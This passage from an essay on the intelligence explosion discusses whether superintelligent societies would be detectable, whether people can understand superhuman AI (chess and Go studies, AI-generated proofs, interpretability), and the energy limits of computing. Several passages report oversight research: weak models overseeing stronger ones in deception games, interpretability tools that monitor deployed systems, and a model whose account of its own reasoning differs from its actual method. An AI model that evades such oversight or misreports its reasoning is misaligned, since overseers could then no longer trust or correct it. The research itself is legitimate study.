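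The owners of the computers could also use extra capacity to add inhabitants instead of speeding up the existing ones. Each individual would be no faster and would have only limited computing power. The society might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter finds it far from obvious that it would keep becoming more intelligent however large it grew.

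If capacity does not grow, he expects new inventions, fashions and art, but considers an intelligence explosion implausible even if the algorithms improve. In the software models discussed earlier, by contrast, growth can reach infinity on a fixed amount of compute.

Hutter then asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if neither insiders nor outsiders perceive one. He compares this to the question of whether a tree falling in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it, and thinks the best way to make progress is to define intelligence more carefully. A definition would help, but people can also discover changes they don't feel. Nobody feels the Earth turning, for example, but a pendulum can reveal it. Insiders could look for such a change by keeping a copy of an old mind and giving it and a new one the same problems and the same amount of computing.

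### The black-hole comparison

Writers on the singularity often compare it to a black hole. According to *A Place at the End of Time*, an object falling towards a black hole appears to an outside observer to freeze at the event horizon. By its own clock, the object crosses the horizon in a finite time, and nothing unusual happens to it there.

Hutter uses the comparison in two ways. From outside, he suggests, a society of fast minds might come to resemble a black hole seen from a safe distance, because observers would treat it as an interesting physical phenomenon and no longer as a society. But he points out that time runs the opposite way in the two cases:

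| | Time for the one inside | What the one outside sees |
|---|---|---|
| Falling into a black hole | Finite | The traveller slows down and never quite crosses the horizon |
| Unlimited speed explosion | Infinite | The insiders speed up, and their whole future is over by a definite date |

This reversal also affects the signals that reach an observer. Light from the falling traveller arrives at a decreasing rate and fades from view, while messages from a fast society could arrive at an increasing rate, leaving outsiders with too much to record. An event horizon also blocks every signal from beyond it, but no law of physics stops a fast computer from sending messages.

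The short post *The event horizon is near* calls the future that Kurzweil describes an "event horizon" rather than a "singularity", because nothing has to become infinite at a horizon. It adds that the horizon looks like a singularity to a fixed observer outside, but always appears further down to someone falling in.

The futurist Alexander Chislenko had proposed something similar in the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, allows many points of entry, and has no settled position. He argued that most people had already reached theirs, since nobody had a good model of how technology and society were changing together. He expected research organisations to build increasingly accurate models and so see further than individuals who lacked them.

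Chislenko also warned that observers tend to watch whatever is about to peak. People had worried about population until its growth slowed, then about energy use, then about expansion into space, and each time all of history seemed to lead up to the latest growth curve. Vinge agreed but argued that computing deserves special attention because it is plausibly connected with superhuman intelligence.

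If Chislenko is right, different observers would lose track of an intelligence explosion at different times. A person without instruments might lose track years before a laboratory that uses AI systems to analyse its recordings does.

### Why compressed information looks like noise

Hutter gives a second argument for disappearance, which doesn't depend on speed. An advanced society has good reasons to compress its information, since this saves memory and brings out regularities. Perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. He suggests that as a society becomes more intelligent, it may therefore look increasingly like noise from outside.

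The middle step is a theorem that any pattern in a message allows a shorter description of it. For example, a few words can describe a million repetitions of "01". Once compression has removed every pattern, nothing distinguishes the message from a series of coin tosses. Most random strings can't be compressed much either, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits.

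But no program can reliably achieve perfect compression, as Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan (2016) explain in *Non-random structures in universal compression and the Fermi paradox*. Suppose a program could find "the first string of a million bits that has no shorter description". That phrase would then be a shorter description of the string, which is a contradiction. So no program can always tell when compression is complete, and real compressed messages may keep some traces of order.

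They suggest several ways to look for those traces. One uses a common compression method that replaces repeated phrases with references to earlier ones. Another measures how far a set of numbers departs from a random distribution. A third relies on Zipf's law, the finding that the second most common word in a human text appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. But they illustrated the randomness test on artificial mixtures of random and regular numbers, so they did not show that it would work on a very advanced society's compressed messages.

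A pattern in a radio signal doesn't prove that intelligence produced it, even if the pattern is the digits of pi, which people sometimes propose as an unmistakable sign. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (Zenil, Adams and colleagues, 2023) argues that natural processes can produce approximations to pi because curved surfaces occur almost everywhere. A listener would also have to work out which number base the sender used and where each digit ended.

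Hutter's argument is also weak because compression suits storage better than computation or communication. A computer usually has to unpack a compressed program before running it. Messages sent over unreliable connections need some repetition so that the receiver can correct errors, and this repetition creates a pattern. Compressed data also look random only to someone who doesn't know the code, and outsiders who had built the first machines might still know it, at least for a while.

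Hutter also mentions the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. The library as a whole contains no information, because the phrase "every possible book" describes it completely. He suggests that a society that produced too much information might become meaningless in the same way. It would have to produce nearly everything, with no preference for the true or useful. Hutter expects the society to compete for resources, which would give it little reason to do that.

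### Messages that look like heat

Lachmann, Newman and Moore, in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, extend the argument from strings of bits to light and radio waves. They ask how much information a sender can transmit with a fixed amount of energy, and find that the most efficient message looks exactly like the glow of a warm object to anyone who doesn't know the code. Their thought experiment has four steps:

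1. The sender has a tube with perfectly reflecting walls and can set up any possible arrangement of light inside it. Each arrangement stands for one message.
2. For a given average energy, the sender conveys the most information by choosing among the arrangements with certain probabilities.
3. The formula for information is the same as the formula for entropy in physics, so these probabilities are the ones that describe light in thermal equilibrium. Such light is called black-body radiation.
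4. The sender opens one end of the tube, and the light carries the message to the receiver.

No set of messages can carry more information than this. If one could, the sender could run it backwards into the tube and obtain a set of arrangements with more information than the maximum.

For a transmitter and receiver of one square metre each, placed a metre apart, one watt of light can carry at most 1.6 × 10^21 bits a second. At that rate, the light would look like the glow of an object at about 86 kelvin. Using 16 times as much power would double the temperature.

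Lachmann and colleagues show that the temperature depends on how much energy the sender uses, so an observer who could not read the message could still work out the transmitter's power by measuring the spectrum, if they knew the transmitter's size and distance. Even at 86 degrees above absolute zero, the source would stand out against the empty sky, which is at about 3 degrees.

The disguise also fails for most practical messages, because it works only if the receiver can record each photon's direction or position as well as its energy and timing, and most receivers can't. If the sender leaves direction unused, or broadcasts without knowing where the receivers are, the best spectrum is that of a warm object in a world with one dimension of space. At low frequencies, the brightness of an ordinary warm object falls with the square of the frequency, but the brightness of this message stays almost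 constant. A one-watt message would also look extremely hot, with a characteristic temperature of about a million degrees.

Lachmann and colleagues call this only a thought experiment because they calculated the limit without showing how to reach it. A real sender would fall short of the limit and leave some pattern in the signal.

### What remains visible

Most data passing through today's data centres are encrypted and look like noise to anyone without the key. Outsiders can still detect the data centres themselves. Neighbours can see the buildings, and engineers can measure the electricity going in, which comes out as an equal amount of heat.

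From these measurements, outsiders could also calculate a limit on how fast a fast-running society was erasing information. By the Landauer limit, a machine that gives off a gigawatt of heat at room temperature can erase at most 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. A reversible computer could do much more computation with the same heat, so outsiders couldn't use the figure to work out how intelligent the machine was, though they could tell that something was using a gigawatt. Chalmers also expects even an inward explosion to have effects outside, although he agrees with Hutter that outsiders probably wouldn't observe the whole process.

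In the 1998 discussion, Benford thought a small part of humanity might take off "beyond view" while most people barely noticed. That group would still have to obey physical law, including the limit on travelling faster than light. They would also have to protect their supplies from everyone they had left behind, and they would need to deal with the rest of humanity to control anything physical.

Vinge disagreed only with the last claim, because he expected such beings to build their own infrastructure before long. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who quoted Benford's comment in full in *Singularity* (1998), doubted that breakdowns and shortages would delay a superintelligence for long. He did find one of Benford's ideas useful, that an individual might pass through a singularity quickly even if a larger group took much longer. Both objections concern how much the departing group would depend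 on other people. Greater independence would not make the group harder to detect, because a separate power supply still produces heat, and building one might be the most conspicuous thing the group did.

Insiders could also talk to people. Hutter allows that the insiders might slow down and pass on information as fast as a human could absorb it, but he expects intelligent interaction to become impossible after a brief period because human brains have limited capacity. If people expanded their brains with technology, the artificial part would soon do nearly all the thinking. Whether a human could follow a superior mind's ideas is a separate question from whether the two could exchange messages.

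The difference in speed need not prevent a conversation. For an insider running a million times faster than a human, an hour's talk would last 114 years, but the insider could leave the talking to a copy that runs at human speed. Hutter expects copying to be easy and virtual lives to run at different speeds. The copy would be badly out of date by the end of the hour, but it could answer questions about the society it had left and then ask for news. Insiders might still prefer not to talk.

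Vinge suggested that people might take such a creation for "another force of nature" rather than an intelligence, which is close to Hutter's picture of a physical phenomenon. This seems unlikely for people who had watched the first machines being built, since they would know the source of the heat even if they had lost track of what the machines were doing. A distant astronomer would not know that history and might see only a faint warm object.

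## Whether people can understand minds better than their own: arguments and experiments

A slow-motion replay would make a fast mind easier to follow, but a mind with better ideas might baffle people at any speed. Vinge based this worry on the history of life. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests variations on living creatures. People can test possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected that machines running such simulations much faster would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals. At that point, he thought, "our old models must be discarded". He also compared people trying to understand such minds to goldfish trying to understand people.

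A goldfish could never be taught what a mortgage is, which shows that one mind can be permanently unable to understand another. But people may have crossed a threshold that goldfish haven't. If so, the goldfish example is weak evidence about whether people can understand machines.

### The argument from prediction

*Event Horizon Thesis*, a wiki entry by steven0461, argues that people can't always predict what a superintelligence would do. If they could, they could do the same things themselves, which would make them superintelligences, and they aren't. Yampolskiy presents a version of this argument as a proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019).

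The argument works against anyone who claims to predict every decision early enough to use the prediction. But some decisions are easy to predict, such as a chess program's move when only one is legal. Someone with a copy of the program could also run it to learn the original's next move without knowing any chess strategy, so perfect prediction doesn't require understanding. People can also understand a system without being able to predict it, as physicists understand pinball well but can't predict the twentieth bounce.

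In chess it is easy to separate four abilities that people often lump together as "understanding":

| Ability | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting actions | Naming a program's next move | Playing as well as the program, or running a copy |
| Predicting outcomes | Saying that the program will win | Knowing its goal and its strength |
| Checking a result | Confirming that the final position is checkmate | Knowing the rules |
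| Grasping why | Explaining why an early sacrifice worked | Ideas that connect the moves to the result |

The argument from prediction rules out only the first of these abilities, and only in part.

### Predicting from goals and from limits

In his 1998 reply to Vinge, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be very good at making the world fit its values, so anyone who knew those values could roughly predict the outcome. He expected the values to come from whoever built the machine, which would leave a fairly small number of plausible futures, which he called tracks.

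He saw two gaps in such predictions. First, it may be hard to work out which arrangement of matter best serves a given value. For example, nobody knows what a universe with as much pleasure as possible would look like. Second, people might predict a future correctly but have no idea what living in it would be like.

A bigger difficulty is that the prediction requires knowing the machine's goal. Bostrom assumed that the machine would have its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake. Developers now shape a model's goals through training, but they can't look up the resulting goals in the finished network. Someone who knows the outcome also still knows little about the method, just as a chess player can expect to lose to a program without knowing which piece to protect.

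Nielsen, also writing in 1998, pointed out that a prediction can be useful without being certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, a forecaster couldn't be sure that Clinton would beat Dole, but could reasonably give that result a very high probability. Nielsen suggested that predictions about a world with superintelligence start with what physics forbids. One such limit is that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, which two groups of researchers proved in 1982 using only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s.

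This example is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be known about a superintelligence, because people discovered a limit on machines they had no idea how to build. But a limit only rules out possibilities, and Nielsen himself was unsure whether anyone could say much about how political and economic institutions would develop.

### Whether human understanding is general

Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly. Theories of language and computation distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones, which can express a huge range of ideas. Humans are general in this sense. He added that even some very stupid computer programs can take in almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail, and that groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one member. He expected people's view of the future to fade into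 a "fog of possibilities" rather than stop at a wall.

The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people universal explainers. He starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. He holds that the ability to create explanations is similarly universal, so a being that has it can in principle understand anything that any other being can. A superintelligence would then differ from people only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with tools.

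The weak step in the argument is from computing to understanding. A person with enough paper could carry out any program by hand, but doing so might not explain anything. If a language model performs a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one word, working out that word by hand at one operation a second would take about 32,000 years, and the person would probably still not know why the model produced it.

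Writing things down also doesn't remove the limit on how much someone can think about at once. Psychologists estimate that people can hold only about four unrelated items in mind. Experts get around this by packing many details into one concept. A chess master, for example, sees a "weak king" where a beginner sees a dozen separate pieces. Whether people could follow a superintelligence may therefore depend on whether its ideas can be broken into pieces that fit in a human mind, which neither Hanson nor Deutsch can settle by argument alone.

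Yampolskiy thinks some of those ideas can't be broken down. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that no explanation of certain AI decisions can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. The only completely accurate account of a large neural network's decision is the network itself, which contains billions of numbers that nobody can take in, and any shorter account leaves something out.

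By that standard, however, people don't understand a kettle of water, because a complete account would follow each of the more than 10^25 molecules in every litre. Someone who knows only the temperature and the air pressure can still say when the water will boil, so an explanation can answer a question while leaving out almost all of the detail.

Yampolskiy's argument is stronger when the details left out of an explanation matter. A bank's lending program might weigh 200 facts about each applicant. "Your income is too low" could be a fair summary of why it rejected most applicants but badly wrong for a few. With a powerful AI system, the few cases where the explanation is wrong could be the dangerous ones.

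### Teaching grandmasters a machine's ideas

Chess programs have played better than people for decades, so researchers can test how much of a superhuman player's knowledge people can learn. Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself without studying human games. Their method had four steps:

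1. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and searched for patterns in the network's internal activity that separated the two. Each pattern was a candidate concept.
2. They kept the concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people.
3. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept, and kept the concepts that helped it choose better moves in new positions.
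4. Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's own solutions, and then solved new puzzles.

All four grandmasters scored higher in the last round, improving from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42%, and 38 to 44%.

This is direct evidence that people can learn from a mind that is better than theirs at a task and didn't get its ideas from them. But each player faced only about a dozen puzzles per round, and no comparison group of grandmasters practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain could be due to practice or luck.

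The third step also removed concepts that were hard to teach, so the experiment can't measure what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people can't understand. The grandmasters learned from examples, without an explanation in words. Choosing the move AlphaZero would choose is closer to predicting its actions than to understanding why they work.

### Go after AlphaGo

The game of Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and strong programs later became available to everyone. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), by Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths, studies the effect on human play by comparing more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have made.

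The quality of human moves in Go had changed little for decades, but it rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and the quality of these new moves improved. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to break with tradition and explore.

Unlike the chess experiment, this study observed players without assigning them to different kinds of training. Players could also have improved partly by memorising the programs' openings, which requires no insight. Still, the study fits poorly with the idea that people can no more understand superhuman play than goldfish can understand human life.

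People have learned to exploit the mistakes of superhuman Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was a poor player in general. Human experts could learn its method and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

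Here people understood an important fact about a player much stronger than themselves, though they needed another machine to find it. The result also supports Hanson's objection to ranking all minds on a single scale, because KataGo was much better than people at Go overall but worse in one kind of position.

### Proofs that people can check but not yet explain

Checking a result and understanding why it is true are easier to tell apart in mathematics than in any game. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Prime numbers thin out irregularly among larger numbers. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains the hypothesis as the claim that their distribution never departs too far from an expected pattern.

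Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A reader who took ten seconds over each line would need about 24 years of full-time work. The computer checks took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describe what they confirmed:

- Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
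- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools showed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several separately written programs accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proofs that they can't accept a false one.

People know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't know why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Another expert told Quanta Magazine, for its blog *Transformation*, that Alpöge's short outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

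The length of the code exaggerates the difficulty. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge had deliberately made the proof long and expected most of it to be unnecessary. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a 300,000-line version meant for reading and another of about 76,000 lines. At ten seconds a line, the first would take about five months to read. Mathematicians have shortened human proofs just as drastically. Paolo Ruffini's 1799 argument that no general formula of the usual kind solves fifth-degree equations took 500 pages and had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824.

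The overall strategy of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is already fairly clear. In its usual form, the hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a function built from the primes lie on one line. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the proof first shows that certain totals calculated from primes stay below a limit over long stretches. It then shows that a zero to the right of the line would push a total past that limit, so no such zero exists. Finally, a symmetry of the function rules out zeros to the left.

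The hard part is the limit on the totals. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements but does not prove any of them outright, and it relies on the Lean code where its own account is incomplete.

Other machine-made proofs have been much easier to understand. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had understood the proof. They found that it connected old concepts in surprising ways but introduced no new ones.

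The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results by how well people have "digested" them. The first, about an idealised fluid, has a paper people can read. The second, about a more realistic fluid, has a clear general strategy but still needs a properly written proof. Alpöge's proof ranks last. Tao (2026) learned some of the key ideas behind an earlier result on fluids by talking on the phone with one of its human authors.

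Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a faster algorithm for computing minimum spanning trees, which are the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Scott Aaronson, in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas. People who can do that have understood a good deal of the argument, even though they didn't invent it.

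These cases suggest that proofs are often hard for people because of their breadth rather than because they require a new kind of thought. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics, and he compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's deep search in chess. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio has said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. One person is unlikely to know all of that well, but a group could divide it up, as Hanson would expect. It is too early to be sure, since nobody has yet explained the whole proof in human terms.

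### When the explanation and the check come apart

A correct proof can come with a readable explanation that is not the reason the proof works. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. The study found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. A reader who trusted the result because a computer had checked it could study the written argument carefully and still learn the wrong reason for the result.

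People now rely on machines to check human work. Torres also mentions that Alessandro Masullo wrote, without AI, a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis. A human expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after the draft went online, readers had reported problems in it that they had used AI models to find.

Mathematicians disagree about how much it matters if they can check a proof but not explain it. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Sanderson describes a widespread view that proofs were always a stand-in for the real goal, human understanding. He wants universities to give credit for new explanations as they do for new proofs. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to give people insight, so the AI's Lean code is not a proof. This is mostly a dispute about the word "proof",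 since the theorem is true either way. But it would be a serious loss if mathematicians could learn only which statements were true, and not why.

### Reading a model's internal workings

Understanding a machine is harder than understanding a proof it produces, and researchers have fully managed it only for small networks. Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network that had learned clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching 112. They found that it turned numbers into rotations around a circle and combined them using trigonometry. Nobody had taught it this method, and few people would think of adding that way, but anyone who knows trigonometry can follow it.

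Larger models are much harder to understand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how one of Anthropic's models arrived at its answers. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools of carrying the 1. People therefore can't rely on a more intelligent machine's account of its own reasoning, even when the machine has no reason to deceive them.

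In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. His team has moved away from that aim towards safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses such tools to help monitor its working systems. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

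This supports Yampolskiy's claim that people can't take in a complete account of a large network. It is weaker evidence that intelligence is what makes a mind hard to understand. Biologists mapped the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and still can't fully explain its behaviour, even though the worm is less intelligent than they are. A partial account could also be enough for some purposes. If a monitor could reliably reveal a system's goals, people could make the kind of prediction Bostrom had in mind without following every step of the system's reasoning.

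### Much stronger systems

AlphaZero and KataGo show that people can learn from a system far better than they are, at least within a game. But people wrote the rules of chess and Go and know exactly what counts as winning. Lean provides a similarly clear standard for proofs. A superintelligence advising a government would have no such standard, and people might not find out for decades whether its advice was good.

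The machines in these studies also had no reason to mislead anyone. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) tested weaker AI models as overseers of stronger ones in four games, some of which involved deception. It estimated how often the overseer would succeed if the other model were 400 Elo points stronger, which in chess means odds of ten to one. The estimates were 52% for debate and 9 to 14% for the other three games, and they fell further as the gap widened. The overseers were language models and the games were simple, so these rates don't apply to people, but human overseers would probably also succeed less often as the gap widened.

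The gap between minds can matter much less when a question is stated precisely. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a checker with ordinary computing power can test many claims made by a dishonest machine with unlimited computing power. The checker asks a series of random questions whose answers have to be consistent with each other. A machine defending a false claim can pass only by luck, and adding rounds makes that as unlikely as needed. This works even for some questions that the checker could never answer alone, such as who would win certain games on enormous boards. It doesn't work for questions like whether a policy is wise, because nobody can state them precisely enough.

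No comparable theorem guarantees that people could grasp why an answer is right. Forecasts based on present systems are also unreliable. According to Zador, Tao said in October 2026 that AI still couldn't make headway on the Riemann hypothesis, and thought people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge released the proof five weeks later. If a leading mathematician can be that wrong about the next few weeks in mathematics, nobody should be confident about how well people will understand machines far more capable than today's.

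Mathematicians could gather better evidence by recording how long people take to explain each machine-made proof. If Deutsch is right, people will eventually explain every proof with enough effort, while Vinge's view implies that they will never explain some of them. No record can prove that a proof will never be explained, but delays that kept growing as machines improved would favour Vinge's view. So far, experts have explained the quasi-Riemann proof in under two weeks, while the full Riemann proof had only partial guides after the same time, but two cases are too few to show a trend.

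Even if people could understand any single result, they might not have time to understand them all. The quasi-Riemann proof was one of 377 results that OpenAI announced on the same day.

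## Measurements of how far present computers are from the physical limits

We can measure how much power an AI system's chips use without understanding the system. Dividing that power by the number of operations per second gives the energy per operation, which we can compare with the limits physicists have calculated.

### Energy per operation in 2026

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, recently began shipping a new generation called Rubin. A 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of these chips can perform up to 1.4 × 10^21 four-bit operations a second in training. That is 7 × 10^-14 joules per operation, about 25 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit at room temperature.

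AI systems can do much of their work with four-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values. With 16-bit numbers, each operation at the same site uses about nine times as much energy. NVIDIA also advertises 2 × 10^21 four-bit operations a second for running finished models. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood assumes that this higher figure relies on skipping calculations with zeros. These are all peak speeds, and real programs usually run slower.

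One arithmetic operation erases more than one bit, but estimates of how many differ widely. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, estimates between N and N log N bits for N-bit numbers, or 4 to 8 bits for a four-bit operation. By that estimate, Rubin uses 3 to 6 million times the minimum energy. However, Takahashi's example for ten-bit numbers comes to about 10^-18 joules, roughly ten times what the formula gives. We could instead count one erased bit for every transistor that switches. An efficient chip might need 30 to 3,000 switches per four-bit operation, and Rubin would then use only 8,000 to 800,000 times the minimum.

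A single switch in a modern chip takes about 10^-17 joules by Takahashi's figures, some 3,500 times the Landauer limit. The rest of the gap comes from the number of switches and from moving data. On recent chips, a 16-bit operation uses about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), while fetching a 16-bit number from main memory uses about 80,000. Chips therefore reuse each number many times, where possible, before fetching another.

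### The limit for ordinary silicon

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient conventional chips could become. CMOS is the transistor technology in almost all of today's processors. They added up two costs:

- **Switching transistors.** This is the energy per switch multiplied by the number of switches. A reliable switch needs perhaps ten to a hundred times the Landauer limit, because random heat would often flip anything weaker.
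- **Charging wires.** This is C × L × N × V², where C is the wire's capacitance per metre (how much charge it takes up per volt), L is the average length, N is the number of wires and V is the voltage.

They gave each quantity a range, such as 0.1 to 0.6 volts for the voltage, and had a computer draw values from these ranges many times. With the middle value of every range, 300 switches use about 5 × 10^-17 joules, and charging 300 wires uses about the same. The energy lost in wires grows with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.6 to 0.1 volts would cut it 36-fold, but transistors leak more current relative to their useful work at very low voltages.

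The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip of the time. The uncertainty was roughly a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

A Rubin data centre is about 180 times below the limit on 16-bit operations and 340 times below it on four-bit ones. The two figures differ because Ho and colleagues assumed that a four-bit operation would use a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, whereas on Rubin it uses about a ninth.

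Rubin's figures cover a whole site, while the H100's covers only the chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *AI energy use* that the main chips use about 40% of the power in AI data centres. If that share applies to an H100 site, Rubin is nearly three times as efficient as the H100 on 16-bit operations, after about four years. This improvement is somewhat slower than the long-run trend of doubling every two years in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). If the long-run trend continued, silicon would reach the central estimate in the early 2040s.

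Energy also limits how cheap computing can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Free chips would have cut the cost of computing by a factor of only 11, and further savings would have required greater efficiency or cheaper power.

The estimate applies to one technology. Ho and colleagues left out reversible, analogue and optical computing, carbon nanotubes, and chips that calculate inside their memory.

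### Comparisons with the brain

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, but nobody knows how to count its operations. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith multiplied the number of signals that pass through the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, each second by the arithmetic needed to imitate each signal. He got 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, with 10^15 as his best guess. Sandberg and Bostrom had estimated in 2008 that simulating every neuron's electrical pulses would take about 10^18 operations a second, and more detailed simulations far more.

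The table shows how much power a Rubin site would need to perform the same number of four-bit operations.

| Estimate | Operations a second | Brain's energy per operation, at 20 watts | Power on Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10^13 | 2 × 10^-12 joules | 0.7 watts |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10^15 | 2 × 10^-14 joules | 71 watts |
| Takahashi | 10^16 | 2 × 10^-15 joules | 710 watts |
| Carlsmith, high | 10^17 | 2 × 10^-16 joules | 7 kilowatts |
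| Sandberg and Bostrom, neuron pulses | 10^18 | 2 × 10^-17 joules | 71 kilowatts |

Depending on the estimate, the chips are either about 30 times more efficient than the brain or thousands of times less efficient. The brain isn't close to the Landauer limit on any estimate. Even in the last row, each operation uses more than 6,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

The forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* argues that the Landauer limit could make further gains in intelligence too expensive before a singularity. Someone replied that a computer as capable as a brain could be 10,000 times less efficient and still cost less to run than the minimum wage in many countries. That seems too generous, since the brain uses about 20 watts, and 10,000 times as much power would cost $20 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. But if Carlsmith's best guess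 of the computation needed to match the brain is right, running that much on Rubin chips would take less than one cent's worth of electricity an hour. Even with his high estimate, it would take about 70 cents' worth. The cost of electricity is therefore unlikely to keep machines at the human level, provided someone has the right program.

A brain learns for its first 20 years on about 3.5 megawatt-hours, which the largest AI data centre could use in 12 seconds. One objection, raised in the post, is that this comparison ignores what evolution put into the brain beforehand. That is a fair point about the difficulty of finding the right design, but copying the design takes very little energy once somebody has found it.

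### Reversible chips

An ordinary chip charges a wire to represent a 1 and then loses that energy as heat. A reversible chip charges the wire gradually and returns most of the energy to a circuit that stores it for the next step. Slower charging loses less energy. If charging takes 20 times the wire's natural response time, the loss is about a tenth of that from sudden charging, and at 200 times it is about a hundredth.

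In 2025, the start-up Vaire Computing tested a silicon chip called Ice River that recovered part of the energy an ordinary circuit would have lost. The test covered only small circuits, not a processor that could run an AI model. The company hopes eventually to improve efficiency about 4,000-fold, which would take silicon well past the limit that Ho and colleagues calculated for chips that don't recover energy. The superconducting memory bit from 2026, described earlier, came close to the Landauer limit, but it stores information and doesn't perform logic.

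In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), Markov doubted that reversible circuits could be made large enough to be useful. He noted that conventional chips lose 30 to 60% of their energy in wires and the amplifiers along them, so reversible logic alone would leave much of the loss. A design that also recovered the energy from its wires would avoid part of this problem.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. If chips run at half speed, it takes two to do the work of one. At the 2023 prices, buying a second H100 for $30,000 to halve a $3,000 electricity bill would make no sense. Reversible chips will become attractive only when hardware is much cheaper relative to power, or when power is so scarce that no one can buy more.

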